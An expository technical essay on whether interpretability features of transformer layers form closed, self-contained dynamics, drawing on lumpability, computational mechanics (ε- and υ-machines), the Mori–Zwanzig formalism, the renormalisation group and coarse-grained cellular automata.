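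A feature can be Markov without being closed even when there is no supply of extra bits. The tent map takes a number $x$ between 0 and 1 to $2x$ if $x$ is below one half and to $2-2x$ otherwise. *Closure measures for coarse-graining of the tent map* uses it to compare measures of closure, recording only whether $x$ is above a threshold. If the threshold is one half and the starting point is uniformly random, the resulting series of binary digits has the same distribution as a series of fair coin tosses, so the feature is Markov, but its gap is 1 bit. Recording $m$ successive digits at a time narrows $x$ down to an interval of length $2^{-m}$, but the next record always contains one new digit, so the gap stays at 1 bit for every $m$.

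An explanation of what a network computes needs closed features. Someone who knew only that $a$ is Markov could correctly report that it flips half the time. That might be enough to forecast how often $a$ will be 1, but it doesn't explain why $a$ flipped on one text and not on another, because that depends on $b_\ell$, which is missing from the description.

The Markov property also depends on the choice of texts. If the version with many bits is run on texts in which $b_0, b_1, b_2, \dots$ are all equal, it behaves exactly like the version with a single $b$, and $a$ is no longer Markov, although the network hasn't changed. A rule that holds for all states doesn't depend on the texts in this way. This difference is much like that between weak and strong lumpability.

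### Attention as an outside input

In a real transformer, the features at one token position usually can't have closed dynamics on their own, because attention brings in information from other positions.

One solution is to use the joint state of all positions, which Dhor and Chen mention but don't pursue. In a model that reads from left to right, later tokens don't affect earlier ones, so the state for position $t$ needs only positions 1 to $t$. For the last position of a 1,024-token text in GPT-2 small, that state still contains 786,432 numbers.

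The alternative is to keep a single position and treat what attention adds there, $u_\ell$, as given. The features are then closed if there is a rule

$$z_{\ell+1} = g_\ell(z_\ell, u_\ell),$$

and the gap for discrete codes becomes $H(Z_{\ell+1} \mid Z_\ell, U_\ell)$. This is a weaker demand. If $b_\ell$ in the XOR example arrived through attention, $a$ would pass, since $a \oplus u$ is a perfectly good rule. What remains unexplained is where $u_\ell$ came from, which requires features at the other positions.

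Calling $u_\ell$ an outside input is also a simplification, because attention uses the vector at the current position to select what to copy from other positions, and can copy from that vector too. Dhor and Chen measured how closely this vector and the attention output are related in the middle layers of three models. They computed a set of functions of the activation, which serve as their features, and used a linear map to predict the attention output from them. They also calculated the largest canonical correlation, which is the highest correlation between any weighted sum of the features and any weighted sum of the attention outputs.

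| Model | Share of attention output's variance explained ($R^2$) | Largest canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.08 | 0.82 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.22 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.16 | 0.95 |

These features therefore can't linearly predict most of the attention output, but they can predict at least one direction in it almost exactly. The low $R^2$ doesn't show whether the rest comes from other tokens, from parts of the current activation that the features leave out, or from a nonlinear function of the features.

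This overlap affects the rule more than it affects the prediction error. Dhor and Chen use linear rules, $z_{\ell+1} \approx A z_\ell + B u_\ell$. If one writes the input as a part that the features predict plus a remainder, $u_\ell = C z_\ell + r_\ell$, the same rule becomes

$$z_{\ell+1} \approx (A + BC)\,z_\ell + B\,r_\ell.$$

The predictions are identical, so the error and the measured distance from closure don't depend on the choice. But the matrix that acts on the features changes from $A$ to $A+BC$. $A$ describes what happens to the features if the attention output stays fixed, while $A+BC$ also includes the effect of the attention output that usually accompanies those features.

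The difference matters for Dhor and Chen because they study the eigenvalues of this matrix, which describe how patterns of features grow, fade or oscillate from one layer to the next. Switching to the second form changed the eigenvalues by 5.2 to 9.1 times their difference between two halves of the data. Dhor and Chen report both versions and leave open which is right.

They also tested whether the layers could share a rule. They fitted one linear rule to transitions from all depths of a model, and compared its error on new data with that of separate rules for each layer:

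| Model | Error with a shared rule | Error with a rule per layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.433 | 0.263 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.417 | 0.326 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.291 | 0.244 |

Dhor and Chen put the penalty for sharing one rule across layers at 39, 22 and 16 per cent, but these figures are the reductions in error from using a separate rule for each layer. Sharing a rule increases the error by about 65, 28 and 19 per cent. The eigenvalues also support using separate rules, since they typically differed between neighbouring layers by 3 to 12 times as much as between two halves of the data. The subscript on $g_\ell$ is therefore necessary, at least for linear rules, and an account of a 36-layer model needs 36 rules.

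### What the skip connection carries

The skip connection, which carries the residual stream directly around each layer, makes some kinds of features much better candidates for closure than others.

Transcoder features describe what an MLP adds to the stream. But the next MLP works on the whole stream, which Dunefsky and colleagues write as the sum of all earlier outputs. With $u_k$ for the attention output at layer $k$ and $y_k$ for the MLP output, the input to the MLP at layer $\ell$ is

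$$\tilde{x}_\ell = x_0 + \sum_{k \le \ell} u_k + \sum_{k < \ell} y_k.$$

The features of the previous MLP describe only the last term of the second sum, $y_{\ell-1}$. Trying to predict the next features from them is like trying to calculate a bank balance from the latest deposit. Suppose the token is "Paris", and the MLP at layer 3 doesn't use this fact but the MLP at layer 4 does. The fact reaches layer 4 through the skip connection, and the transcoder features at layer 3 don't represent it.

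MLP features are not Markov, because the features of layers 0 to 2 may help predict those of layer 4 even when the layer 3 features are known. All the earlier MLP features together are still not enough, because the residual stream also contains the original token vector and the attention outputs. Features from an SAE trained on the residual stream itself are more likely to be closed, because the stream at each layer already includes all these contributions. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) similarly finds that the stream's movement from layer to layer doesn't fully determine the computation, so it also uses the stream's location at selected layers to detect faulty reasoning.

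Cross-layer transcoders depend on the past by design, since their features also write to later layers. In the diagrams that Ameisen and colleagues construct, the input to a feature is a sum of contributions from features at all earlier layers, at the same token position or earlier ones. The natural state for a closure test is therefore the whole collection so far, $(a^1, \dots, a^\ell)$, at all relevant positions. Since the old features are simply carried over, only the new ones need predicting, and for discrete codes the gap is

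$$H(a^{\ell+1} \mid a^1, \dots, a^\ell).$$

The diagrams also rely on information that these features don't supply. Ameisen and colleagues fix the attention patterns at their values from the original model's run, and they add error nodes for whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. The error nodes influence later features but have no inputs in the diagram, so they are outside inputs in much the same sense as $u_\ell$. If they contribute heavily to a feature, the earlier features alone don't account for it.

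Including all earlier layers in the state makes closure easier to achieve but less informative about the individual steps. In an unfaithful replacement of the kind that *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes, the early features could still determine everything that follows. The replacement could therefore pass a closure test while misrepresenting the order of the network's steps.

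The skip connection can also make closure look better than it is. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* cites Razzhigaev and colleagues, who found that a linear map relates the activations of neighbouring layers almost perfectly, and other researchers, who found that they could remove many layers with little loss. If a layer hardly changes the stream, most features will be easy to predict because they stay about the same. A low error is stronger evidence of closure if the rule also predicts better than assuming the layer does nothing, or if it holds for the features that do change.

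A linear relation between full states also does not guarantee that a smaller set of features is closed. Suppose a layer rotates two coordinates by 45 degrees, which is a linear operation. The new first coordinate is about $0.71x_1 - 0.71x_2$, so if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and have equal variance, $x_1$ explains only half of the new coordinate's variance.

### Steps in depth and steps along the tokens

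A transformer's computation runs from layer to layer and from token to token, and one could treat either direction as time. Closure as defined here is about layers, but much of the theory of prediction is about sequences, so the two directions are easy to confuse.

A single forward pass has a fixed number of steps in depth, 12 in GPT-2 small, and each applies a different function. Steps along the tokens reuse the same weights and can continue for as long as the text does. Each brings in a new token, which the text so far usually doesn't determine.

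The output of layer 5 at a position is the input to layer 6 at that position, so a rule connecting their features can describe a mechanism. But the final vector at token 5 is not an input to the computation at token 6. Attention at each layer uses the earlier tokens' vectors at that same layer, so the final vector at token 5 can influence what follows only through the token the model produces from it. A rule connecting the final-layer features of successive tokens would describe how the represented information changes through the text, but not how one vector produces the next.

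A feature may be closed in depth but not along the tokens, or the reverse. "The present token is *the*" could persist unchanged through many layers, which makes it closed in depth, but it gives little information about the next token. "The text is inside a quotation" follows a simple rule along the tokens, at least where quotations aren't nested, because it changes only at quotation marks. In depth, it may first appear at layer 5, once attention has gathered the earlier quotation marks, and the features at layer 4 might not determine it.

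Leaving out information also has a different effect across token positions, where it can increase the number of dimensions needed for prediction. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) studies small transformers trained to predict the actions of interacting agents. An ideal predictor keeps a belief state, the probabilities of the hidden conditions given everything observed so far. This takes 8 dimensions if all actions are visible, but about 22 if one agent's actions are hidden, because each observation then settles less about the hidden conditions and more of the history becomes relevant. In the trained networks, 95 per cent of the variance in the final-layer residual stream was captured by 16 dimensions on average when all actions were visible, and by 27 when only some were. The number was higher with hidden actions in all ten comparisons.

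## Causal states and three kinds of closure

The Kemeny–Snell condition tests a grouping that someone has already chosen. The splitting method for bisimulation constructs groups, but it needs a full list of the states and their transition probabilities. Computational mechanics, a theory of random processes that the physicist James Crutchfield and his colleagues have developed since the late 1980s, can derive the states from the sequences that a process produces alone. It distinguishes two histories only when they lead to different predictions about the future.

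### From histories to causal states

Take a process that produces one symbol at a time from a discrete set, with statistics that don't change over time. Write $\overleftarrow{x}$ for everything it has produced so far and $\overrightarrow{X}$ for everything still to come. Two histories are equivalent if they give the same probabilities for every possible future:

$$\overleftarrow{x} \sim_\epsilon \overleftarrow{x}' \iff P(\overrightarrow{X} \mid \overleftarrow{x}) = P(\overrightarrow{X} \mid \overleftarrow{x}').$$

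In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) define a causal state as a class of equivalent histories. They use "causal" in a weak sense, which requires only that one kind of event regularly follow another.

For example, suppose a device repeatedly tosses a fair coin to decide whether to print a 0 or a pair of 1s. The probabilities for the next digit depend only on whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is odd or even. If it is odd, the next digit is certainly 1. If it is even, 0 and 1 are equally likely. The process therefore has two causal states, "even" and "odd". No fixed number of recent digits is always enough to tell them apart, because a run of 1s can be longer than any such number.

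Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that causal states are sufficient for prediction, meaning that they predict the future as well as complete histories do. They also prove that any other grouping of histories with equal predictive power may split causal states but cannot mix them, apart from histories with probability zero. For instance, recording the exact number of 1s since the last 0 predicts equally well but splits "even" and "odd" into infinitely many states. Recording only the last digit mixes them, since a history that ends in 1 may belong to either, and this raises the average uncertainty about the next digit from 0.67 to 0.87 bits. Causal states are therefore the smallest set of states that predicts as well as possible, and the only one of that size.

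The present causal state and the next symbol determine the next causal state. In the example, printing a 0 leaves the device in "even", and printing a 1 switches it to the other state. The sequence of causal states is always Markov, even if the sequence of symbols isn't. The causal states and their transition probabilities make up the process's ε-machine (epsilon-machine), which *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017) likens to the process's equations of motion.

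An observer who starts watching in the middle of a run of 1s can't tell which state the device is in until the first 0 appears. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) distinguishes transient causal states, which an observer passes through while working out the device's state, from recurrent ones, which the process keeps returning to.

### A second machine for a coarse description

Now suppose that $X$ is a detailed process and that $Z_t = f(X_t)$ is a coarse description of it. $Z$ has an ε-machine of its own, which uses only the history of $Z$. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, define another, the υ-machine (upsilon-machine), which uses the detailed history but predicts only the coarse future:

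$$\overleftarrow{x} \sim_\upsilon \overleftarrow{x}' \iff P(\overrightarrow{Z} \mid \overleftarrow{x}) = P(\overrightarrow{Z} \mid \overleftarrow{x}').$$

Its states keep every detail of $X$ that helps to predict $Z$ and discard the rest.

The two machines can be very different. In the three-state chain used earlier to illustrate lumpability, with the groups $A = \{1\}$ and $B = \{2,3\}$ and the third row $(0.1, 0.4, 0.5)$, each state has a different probability of moving to $A$, so the υ-machine has three states. For an observer who sees only the groups, this probability is different for each number of steps since the last $A$. The ε-machine of the groups therefore has infinitely many states, even though the groups carry less detail than the chain.

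### The definitions of closure

Rosas and colleagues define three ways in which $Z$ can be self-contained:

- **Informational closure:** the detailed history adds nothing to the coarse history when predicting the coarse future, so $I(\overleftarrow{X}_t; \overrightarrow{Z}_{t+1} \mid \overleftarrow{Z}_t) = 0$.
- **Causal closure:** the υ-machine and the ε-machine of $Z$ have the same states, up to relabelling.
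- **Computational closure:** merging causal states of $X$ gives the causal states of $Z$. If $E_t$ is the causal state of $X$ and $E'_t$ that of $Z$, there is a function $f^*$ with $E'_t = f^*(E_t)$.

Causal closure gets its name from intervention. If $Z$ captures every difference that matters for its future, one can control that future without attending to the details. *Emergence* (2025), a review, gives the example of changing a computer's software, which reliably controls the hardware whatever its individual electrons are doing. This is guaranteed only if $X$ is fully observed and its transition probabilities stay the same under intervention. In a neural network, one can observe every activation, and a layer applies the same function to edited and unedited activations. But a rule for the features that holds on ordinary text may fail on edited activations.

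The three versions of the chain differ in which kinds of closure they have:

| Third row of $P$ | States of υ-machine | States of the groups' ε-machine | Informationally and causally closed | Computationally closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) | 2 | 2 | yes | yes |
| (0.1, 0.4, 0.5) | 3 | infinitely many | no | no |
| (0.1, 0.15, 0.75) | 3 | 2 | no | yes |

### How the closures are related

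The first theorem of Rosas and colleagues is that informational and causal closure are equivalent, even though one compares amounts of information and the other compares whole machines. If the coarse history predicts the coarse future as well as the detailed history does, then the ε-machine's states predict $Z$ as well as possible. The υ-machine's states are the coarsest that predict $Z$ this well, so each of them must be a union of ε-machine states. They are therefore also a grouping of coarse histories, and the ε-machine's states are the coarsest such grouping that predicts $Z$ equally well. Each set of states is at least as coarse as the other, so they are the same.

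Their second theorem is that causal closure implies computational closure. Two detailed histories that give the same predictions for $X$ also give the same predictions for $Z$, because $Z$ is a function of $X$. The υ-machine's states are therefore unions of causal states of $X$. Under causal closure, these states are also the causal states of $Z$, as computational closure requires.

This argument requires $Z_t$ to depend only on the present $X_t$. Suppose instead that $Z_t$ records the last two tosses of a fair coin. The coin has a single causal state, because past tosses don't help predict the next one. $Z$ is informationally closed, because its history contains everything in the coin's history. But the latest toss will appear again in the next record, so $Z$ has two causal states, which can't be formed by merging the coin's single state. Rosas and colleagues give a different counterexample,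 in which $Z$ records a Markov chain with a one-step delay. It fails if the chain is random, because the chain's history contains the next delayed value and $Z$'s history doesn't, so $Z$ isn't informationally closed.

Computational closure doesn't imply the other two, as the last row of the table shows. Rosas and colleagues give a more extreme example with four states. States 1 and 3 each move to 1 or 2 with equal probability, and states 2 and 4 each move to 3 or 4 with equal probability. If the groups are $\{1,2\}$ and $\{3,4\}$ and the starting distribution is uniform, the sequence of groups looks like tosses of a fair coin. This sequence has only one causal state, which trivially results from merging all the causal states of the chain, so the grouping is computationally closed. But the exact state determines the next group with certainty, so the coarse description lacks one bit of information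 about the next group. The feature $a$ that flips according to a new hidden bit at every layer has the same defect. Computational closure is therefore too weak a test for features that are supposed to explain what a network does.

Informational closure is also slightly weaker than closure as defined for features, because it allows predictions to use the whole coarse history. Rosas and colleagues illustrate this with a cycle $a \to b \to c \to d \to a$ and the groups $A = \{a,b\}$ and $B = \{c,d\}$. The groups repeat in the pattern $A, A, B, B$. The present group alone does not determine the next one, but the two most recent groups do, so the process is informationally closed.

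The link to lumpability explains this difference. If a stationary chain can get from any state to any other and has no fixed cycle, strong lumpability implies informational closure. The converse holds if the coarse process is also Markov. Rosas and colleagues extend the result to non-Markov processes by applying it to their causal states, which are always Markov. If the causal states satisfy the same conditions as the chain, informationally closed descriptions correspond to strongly lumpable groupings of them. Computational closure corresponds to weak lumpability, which depends on the starting distribution, so a small departure from the stationary distribution can destroy the closure. Existing algorithms for finding lumpable groupings can therefore search for closed descriptions once the causal states are known.

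### A gas with 40 molecules

One of Rosas and colleagues' case studies is the Ehrenfest model, a simplified version of gas moving between two connected bottles. There are $n$ molecules in two chambers. At each step, the model picks a molecule at random and moves it to the other chamber with probability $q$. For $n = 40$, the detailed state is one of $2^{40}$ arrangements, about 1.1 trillion, and the coarse state is the number $z$ of molecules in the first chamber, which has only 41 possible values. This number changes with the probabilities

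$$P(z \to z-1) = q\,\frac{z}{n}, \qquad P(z \to z+1) = q\,\frac{n-z}{n}, \qquad P(z \to z) = 1-q.$$

If 30 molecules are in the first chamber, the count falls to 29 with probability $0.75q$ and rises to 31 with probability $0.25q$, regardless of which 30 they are. The chain is strongly lumpable, so the count is closed in all three senses. One can simulate this count exactly without tracking individual molecules. In the run that Rosas and colleagues show, the count fluctuates around 20.

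The paper also studies a Hopfield network, a simple neural network that stores patterns in its connections. Its coarse description has one number per stored pattern, measuring how closely the network's current activity matches that pattern. Because the connections are built from the patterns and no information bypasses them, the input to each neuron is a weighted sum of these numbers. The numbers therefore determine the probabilities of the whole next state, and so of their own next values. A transformer's skip connection does carry other information forward, so the result doesn't transfer directly to transformers.

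### The lattice of closed levels

A system can have several closed descriptions, some coarser than others. Another case study follows a walker on a network of communities, with strong links inside each community and weak links between them. There are two communities of 10 nodes and three of 20, so the walker's exact position can take 80 values, the community it is in can take five, and the size of that community can take two. The descriptions by community and by community size are both closed.

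Rosas and colleagues show that closed descriptions form a lattice, meaning that any two of them have a finest closed description coarser than both and a coarsest closed description finer than both. The lattice runs from the full state to a constant that discards everything.

In a network, which has no randomness, pooling two sets of closed features preserves closure because each set follows its own rule. In a random system, pooling can break closure. For example, suppose two coins are each unpredictable even from the full state, but a hidden bit determines whether they will land the same way up. Each coin is closed by itself, but the pair is not, because predicting whether they will match requires the hidden bit.

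Many closed descriptions are uninteresting, which is a problem for any criterion based on closure alone. If part of the state is pure noise, that part is closed, because nothing predicts it. If the state contains two copies of the same process, each copy is a separate closed description. Rosas and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the ε-machines of the closed descriptions instead of the descriptions themselves. The two copies have the same ε-machine, and the noise has an ε-machine with one state, as a constant does.

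### Merging activations that have the same future

Rosas and colleagues assume discrete values and statistics that don't change over time. Neither holds for the layers of a transformer. But the idea behind the υ-machine needs only a way to decide whether two states have the same future, and in a network one can find out by running the remaining layers. Let $x$ and $x'$ be two activation states at layer $\ell$, and let $x_k$ and $x'_k$ be the states that they lead to at a later layer $k$. The two states belong to the same class if

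$$\varphi_k(x_k) = \varphi_k(x'_k) \quad \text{for every } k > \ell.$$

The layers are deterministic, so probabilities are no longer needed. Each class corresponds to one sequence of future features, $(z_{\ell+1}, z_{\ell+2}, \dots, z_L)$, where $L$ is the last layer. The classes are always closed, since deleting the first item of the sequence gives the class at the next layer.

In the XOR example with a single hidden bit $b$, a lumpability test on $a$ alone shows only that $a$ isn't closed. Merging states that have the same future can also recover the missing variable $b$. With at least two layers left, the next two values of $a$ are $a \oplus b$ and $a$, which together determine both bits, so all four states have different futures and stay separate. With one layer left, only $a \oplus b$ matters, and the four states merge into two classes.

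An existing dictionary can fail to match these classes in two ways. If two activations have the same code but belong to different classes, the dictionary omits a difference that affects later features. If they have different codes but belong to the same class, the dictionary records a difference that affects no later feature. A lumpability test detects only the first kind.

The classes are better used as a standard for judging features than as features themselves. Computing them requires running the rest of the network, so they have the same fault as copying the final prediction back to every earlier layer. They also depend on the later dictionaries and inherit any omissions from them, though using the model's output probabilities as the only target avoids that dependence. If a simple encoder at layer 10 produced codes that matched the classes, it would have found, in the activation itself,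 what the later layers use.

### Systems with inputs

Treating the attention output as an external input requires a version of the theory for systems that receive an input at every step. In this literature, a transducer is a machine that takes an input, produces an output and updates its memory state, possibly at random. (It is unrelated to the transcoders used in interpretability.) *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) introduces the ε-transducer, whose states are classes of input-output histories. Two histories belong to the same class if they give the same output probabilities for every possible sequence of future inputs.

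Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, use transducers to simplify the simulated worlds in which developers test AI agents. A transducer's inputs are the agent's actions, and its outputs are what the agent observes. Two memory states can be merged without the agent detecting the difference if, for every input, they give the same probabilities for the output and for the next group of states. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri prove that if a model's memory contains only information from the past, merging states in this way always produces the ε-transducer, which is the smallest such model. The transducers' transition rules may change from step to step, as they must if the steps are layers.

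In a transformer, the input at each step would be the attention output $u_\ell$ and the output would be the features. If the bit $b_\ell$ in the XOR example arrives through attention, the states reduce to the two values of $a$. But the definition is stricter than a test on ordinary text, because it covers every possible sequence of inputs, including attention outputs that never occur together with the features.

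Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri also find that the smallest model isn't the easiest to interpret. Some transducers can be made smaller than merging states allows, but only if some of the model's "probabilities" are negative. The predictions remain correct, but one can no longer read the model as moving from state to state.

Boyd, Nowak and colleagues (2025), in *From monoliths to modules*, study networks of transducers that feed into each other without loops. They simplify such a network by removing whole components, ignoring the outputs of those downstream of the part of interest and treating the outputs of those upstream as given. In their model of a Mars rover, the part that tracks position is enough for planning a route by day, while the parts for weather, power and temperature are enough at night, when the rover stands still.

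Token positions in a left-to-right transformer also form a network without loops. This suggests using the vectors at earlier positions as the input to each position because, unlike the attention output, they don't depend on that position's own vector. Boyd and colleagues prove that combining the smallest predictive models of the components gives the smallest predictive model of the whole, so in principle one could describe each position separately and then combine the descriptions. But their components use the same rule at every step, so the theorem would first have to be extended to layers with different weights.

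### Can anyone build these machines for a language model?

The main objection to this approach is that the ε-machines are too large to build. *Tools for network dynamics* warns that systems with many parts and irregular connections may have a very large number of causal states. Rosas and colleagues say the main obstacle to applying their theory to data is estimating large ε-machines. Boyd and colleagues acknowledge that their measures require probabilities over long histories, which can be intractable to compute, and report no empirical cases.

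Nearly every activation in a language model may have a unique code and a unique sequence of future codes. Exact merging would then leave almost every activation in a separate class.

This is a serious objection to deriving features from causal states, but a much weaker one to testing features for closure. Because informational and causal closure are equivalent, a researcher can test whether the two machines coincide without constructing either, by training the two predictors described earlier, one on the features and one on the full activation.

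The derivation is easier for a network than for most natural systems, because a researcher can run any activation forward and see what follows, instead of estimating the probabilities of futures from recorded histories, as one must with a gas or a brain. The number of classes depends on how much of the future one wants to predict. If the target is only whether a single feature is on or off at each of six remaining layers, there are at most $2^6 = 64$ classes. For artificial data from small known processes, one can calculate an ideal predictor's belief states exactly, and researchers have found these states in trained transformers.

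Larger targets are usually handled by approximation. Boyd and colleagues suggest limiting how far back or ahead one looks, and Rosas and colleagues point to algorithms for finding approximately lumpable groupings. One could also merge activations whose future features are nearly the same. But as Spork and colleagues' line of states illustrates, a tolerance can allow several equally good groupings. Approximate causal states therefore generally lack the uniqueness that is a large part of exact causal states' appeal as an answer to the problem of many dictionaries.

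## Coarse-graining in statistical physics

Physicists had closed descriptions of gases and fluids long before anyone defined causal states. They usually find such descriptions by looking for quantities that change slowly.

### Slow variables and fast ones

Suppose the air is denser at one end of a long pipe than at the other. Each molecule collides with others billions of times a second, so its velocity changes almost at once. But collisions don't create or destroy molecules, so the density can even out only if molecules travel along the pipe. *Another derivation of generalized Langevin equations* (2015) gives this as the reason large-scale variations in mass, energy and momentum change slowly. These quantities are conserved, so a variation in them can disappear only by transport across its whole length, whereas other local quantities settle within a few collision times.

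By the time the density has changed noticeably, the molecules' original velocities no longer matter. Only the average effect of the collisions does, and it depends on the local density, temperature and flow. The current values of these quantities therefore determine how they will change.

Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, estimate how much a variable's slowness helps prediction. For a cubic centimetre of argon at fixed temperature and pressure, specifying the fluctuating internal energy takes 33.3 bits, and 87 per cent of that information still helps to predict the energy a millisecond later. Specifying every molecule takes $6.6 \times 10^{20}$ bits, and only half of that information helps to predict the molecules' state a nanosecond later. But whether a variable counts as slow depends on the interval between observations. If someone measures the pressure and energy of a litre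 of gas once a year, each measurement is useless for predicting the next.

### What dropping a variable costs

Suppose a system has two variables, and we keep $x$ and drop $y$:

$$x_{t+1} = a x_t + b y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = c x_t + d y_t.$$

The number $d$ is the fraction of $y$ that survives each step. Applying the second equation repeatedly expresses $y_t$ through its starting value and the earlier values of $x$. Substituting this into the first equation gives

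$$x_{t+1} = a x_t + bc\sum_{k=0}^{t-1} d^k x_{t-1-k} + b\,d^t y_0.$$

This equation is exact. The first term is a Markov rule for $x$. The sum is a memory term, which arises because earlier values of $x$ affected $y$, and $y$ now affects $x$. The last term is the effect of $y_0$, which an observer of $x$ alone doesn't know.

After three steps, the next value is $x_4 = a x_3 + bc(x_2 + d x_1 + d^2 x_0) + b d^3 y_0$. The weights of the terms after the first are:

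| | $x_2$ | $x_1$ | $x_0$ | $y_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $d = 0.1$ | $bc$ | $0.1\,bc$ | $0.01\,bc$ | $0.001\,b$ |
| $d = 0.9$ | $bc$ | $0.9\,bc$ | $0.81\,bc$ | $0.729\,b$ |

By then, the starting value of $y$ has almost no effect if $d = 0.1$, but still has 73 per cent of its original effect if $d = 0.9$.

Even with a small $d$, the value $x_2$ keeps its full weight, so a fast $y$ isn't enough to make $x$ closed. But if $x$ is also slow, its recent values are all close to $x_t$. We can then add up the weights and write

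$$x_{t+1} \approx \Big(a + \frac{bc}{1-d}\Big)x_t.$$

With $a = 0.95$, $bc = 0.02$ and $d = 0.1$, this rule multiplies $x$ by 0.972 at each step, and the exact long-run factor is 0.973. The dropped variable affects the law only by changing a coefficient, just as molecular collisions appear in the laws of fluids as viscosity.

If $y$ is slow, one can use the history of $x$ instead. Two successive values of $x$ reveal $y$, because $b y_{t-1} = x_t - a x_{t-1}$, and substituting this gives the exact rule

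$$x_{t+1} = (a+d)\,x_t + (bc - ad)\,x_{t-1}.$$

Shalizi and Moore describe the same choice for magnets whose response depends on their past. One can predict the response either from the history of applied fields or from the present field and the magnetisation. In a network, history is a poor substitute for the hidden variables, because recovering thousands of them from a single feature would generally take thousands of past values, and a forward pass has only dozens of layers.

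### The Mori–Zwanzig formalism

The Mori–Zwanzig formalism, which physicists use to derive macroscopic laws from microscopic ones, splits the dynamics into a Markov term, a memory term and a term from unknown initial details. *Projection operators in statistical mechanics* (te Vrugt and Wittkowski, 2020) introduces the formalism to students. *The Mori-Zwanzig formulation of deep learning* (Venturi and Li, 2022) applies it to the layers of a neural network.

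Let $g_n$ describe the system at layer $n$, and let $R_n$ be the linear operator that takes $g_n$ to $g_{n+1}$. A projection $P_n$ keeps the chosen variables, and $Q_n = I - P_n$ keeps the rest. Then

$$g_{n+1} = \underbrace{R_n P_n g_n}_{\text{Markov}} + \underbrace{R_n \sum_{m=0}^{n-1} \Phi_{n,m} P_m g_m}_{\text{memory}} + \underbrace{R_n \Phi_{n,0}\, Q_0 g_0}_{\text{noise}},$$

where $\Phi_{n,m} = Q_n R_{n-1} \cdots Q_{m+1} R_m$ follows the discarded part from layer $m$ to layer $n$. In the two-variable example, $P$ sets $y$ to zero, and $\Phi$ supplies the powers of $d$. Physicists call the last term noise because they usually can't track the discarded variables and model them as random, although the term itself need not involve any chance.

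Venturi and Li take $g_n$ to be a probability distribution over activations, or the expected value of a function of the output, because a network's nonlinear layers act linearly on these but not on the activations themselves. Their projections can differ from layer to layer, which would be necessary if each layer had its own dictionary.

The equation holds whether or not the variables are well chosen. As *Mathematical and Physical Ideas for Climate Science* (2013) points out, it doesn't simplify the problem by itself, since calculating the memory requires following the discarded variables. The simplification comes from a separation of time scales, in which the discarded variables change much faster than the kept ones and soon lose all correlation with their past. According to *Multi-level Dynamical Systems* (2012), one can then neglect the memory and treat the last term as white noise, which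 is uncorrelated from one moment to the next.

Some approximations also fail if the law changes with time. *Mori-Zwanzig projection operator formalism for systems with time-dependent Hamiltonians* (2019) shows that, even for slow variables, one can't use the present law in place of the earlier ones to calculate the memory. Transformers have the same problem because each layer has its own weights.

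Venturi and Li derive conditions under which a network's memory fades with depth, so that a shallower network could approximate it. But they assume random noise at every layer, with a distribution chosen so that each layer's operator shrinks differences. An ordinary transformer adds no such noise during a forward pass, so their result doesn't show that its memory fades.

The formalism also doesn't identify the slow variables. Shalizi and Moore propose starting with whatever one can observe and refining the description until it is Markov. The coarsest such refinement consists of causal states, and it can be very large if there is no clear gap between fast and slow variables. Spin glasses, which are magnetic materials with conflicting interactions, respond on time scales that span sixteen orders of magnitude. Shalizi and Moore argue that even these have a Markov description, but its variables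 are the probabilities of an enormous number of temporarily stable arrangements.

### The renormalisation group

Physicists also simplify systems with the renormalisation group, a method of removing detail a little at a time to see which parts of the description become more important. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) divides each round into coarse-graining, which eliminates the finest variables, and rescaling, which makes what is left comparable with the original.

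A standard example is a chain of spins, each of which is up ($s_i = 1$) or down ($s_i = -1$). The probability of an arrangement is proportional to

$$\exp\Big(K\sum_i s_i s_{i+1} + h\sum_i s_i\Big),$$

where $K$ is the tendency of neighbours to align and $h$ is a magnetic field. Such parameters are called couplings. One round works as follows:

1. Merge the arrangements that differ only in every second spin, by adding up their probabilities.
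2. Renumber the remaining spins so that neighbours are again one unit apart. They form a chain of the same kind, with new couplings $K'$ and $h'$.
3. Compare the new couplings with the old. For a weak field, $K' \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\cosh 2K$ and $h' \approx h\,(1+\tanh 2K)$.

Starting from $K = 1$ and $h = 0.01$, three rounds of coarse-graining reduce $K$ to 0.66, 0.35 and 0.11, while $h$ rises to 0.020, 0.037 and 0.059. At larger scales, the spins influence each other less and the field matters more.

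Physicists call couplings that grow under coarse-graining relevant and those that shrink irrelevant. These labels are most precise near a fixed point, which is a set of couplings that coarse-graining leaves unchanged. Systems with different microscopic details can approach the same fixed point, and they then behave alike on large scales.

In this example, each round replaces a model with a coarser model of the same chain, and the chain does not change over time. Closure, however, requires being able to follow a coarse description from one time step to the next. Physicists combine the two ideas when they coarse-grain a rule of motion.

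### Coarse-grained cellular automata

Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, did this for cellular automata. Their automata are rows of cells that each hold 0 or 1 and all update at once, according to a fixed rule that depends on a cell and its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules. A coarse-graining $P$ turns each block of $N$ cells into one coarse cell, and it succeeds if there is a coarse rule $g$ such that

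$$P\big(f^N(a)\big) = g\big(P(a)\big) \quad \text{for every row } a,$$

where $f^N$ means $N$ steps of the original rule. This is the closure condition for features, except that one coarse step covers several fine ones.

Rule 146 sets a cell to 1 if the cell and its two neighbours are 001, 100 or 111, and to 0 otherwise. It produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld group the cells in threes and give a block the value 1 only if all three cells are 1. Under rule 146, three 1s in a row can only come from five in a row, which can only come from seven, which can only come from nine. A block is therefore all 1s after three steps exactly when it and both its neighbouring blocks were all 1s at the start. The coarse rule is therefore rule 128, under which patches of 1s steadily shrink.

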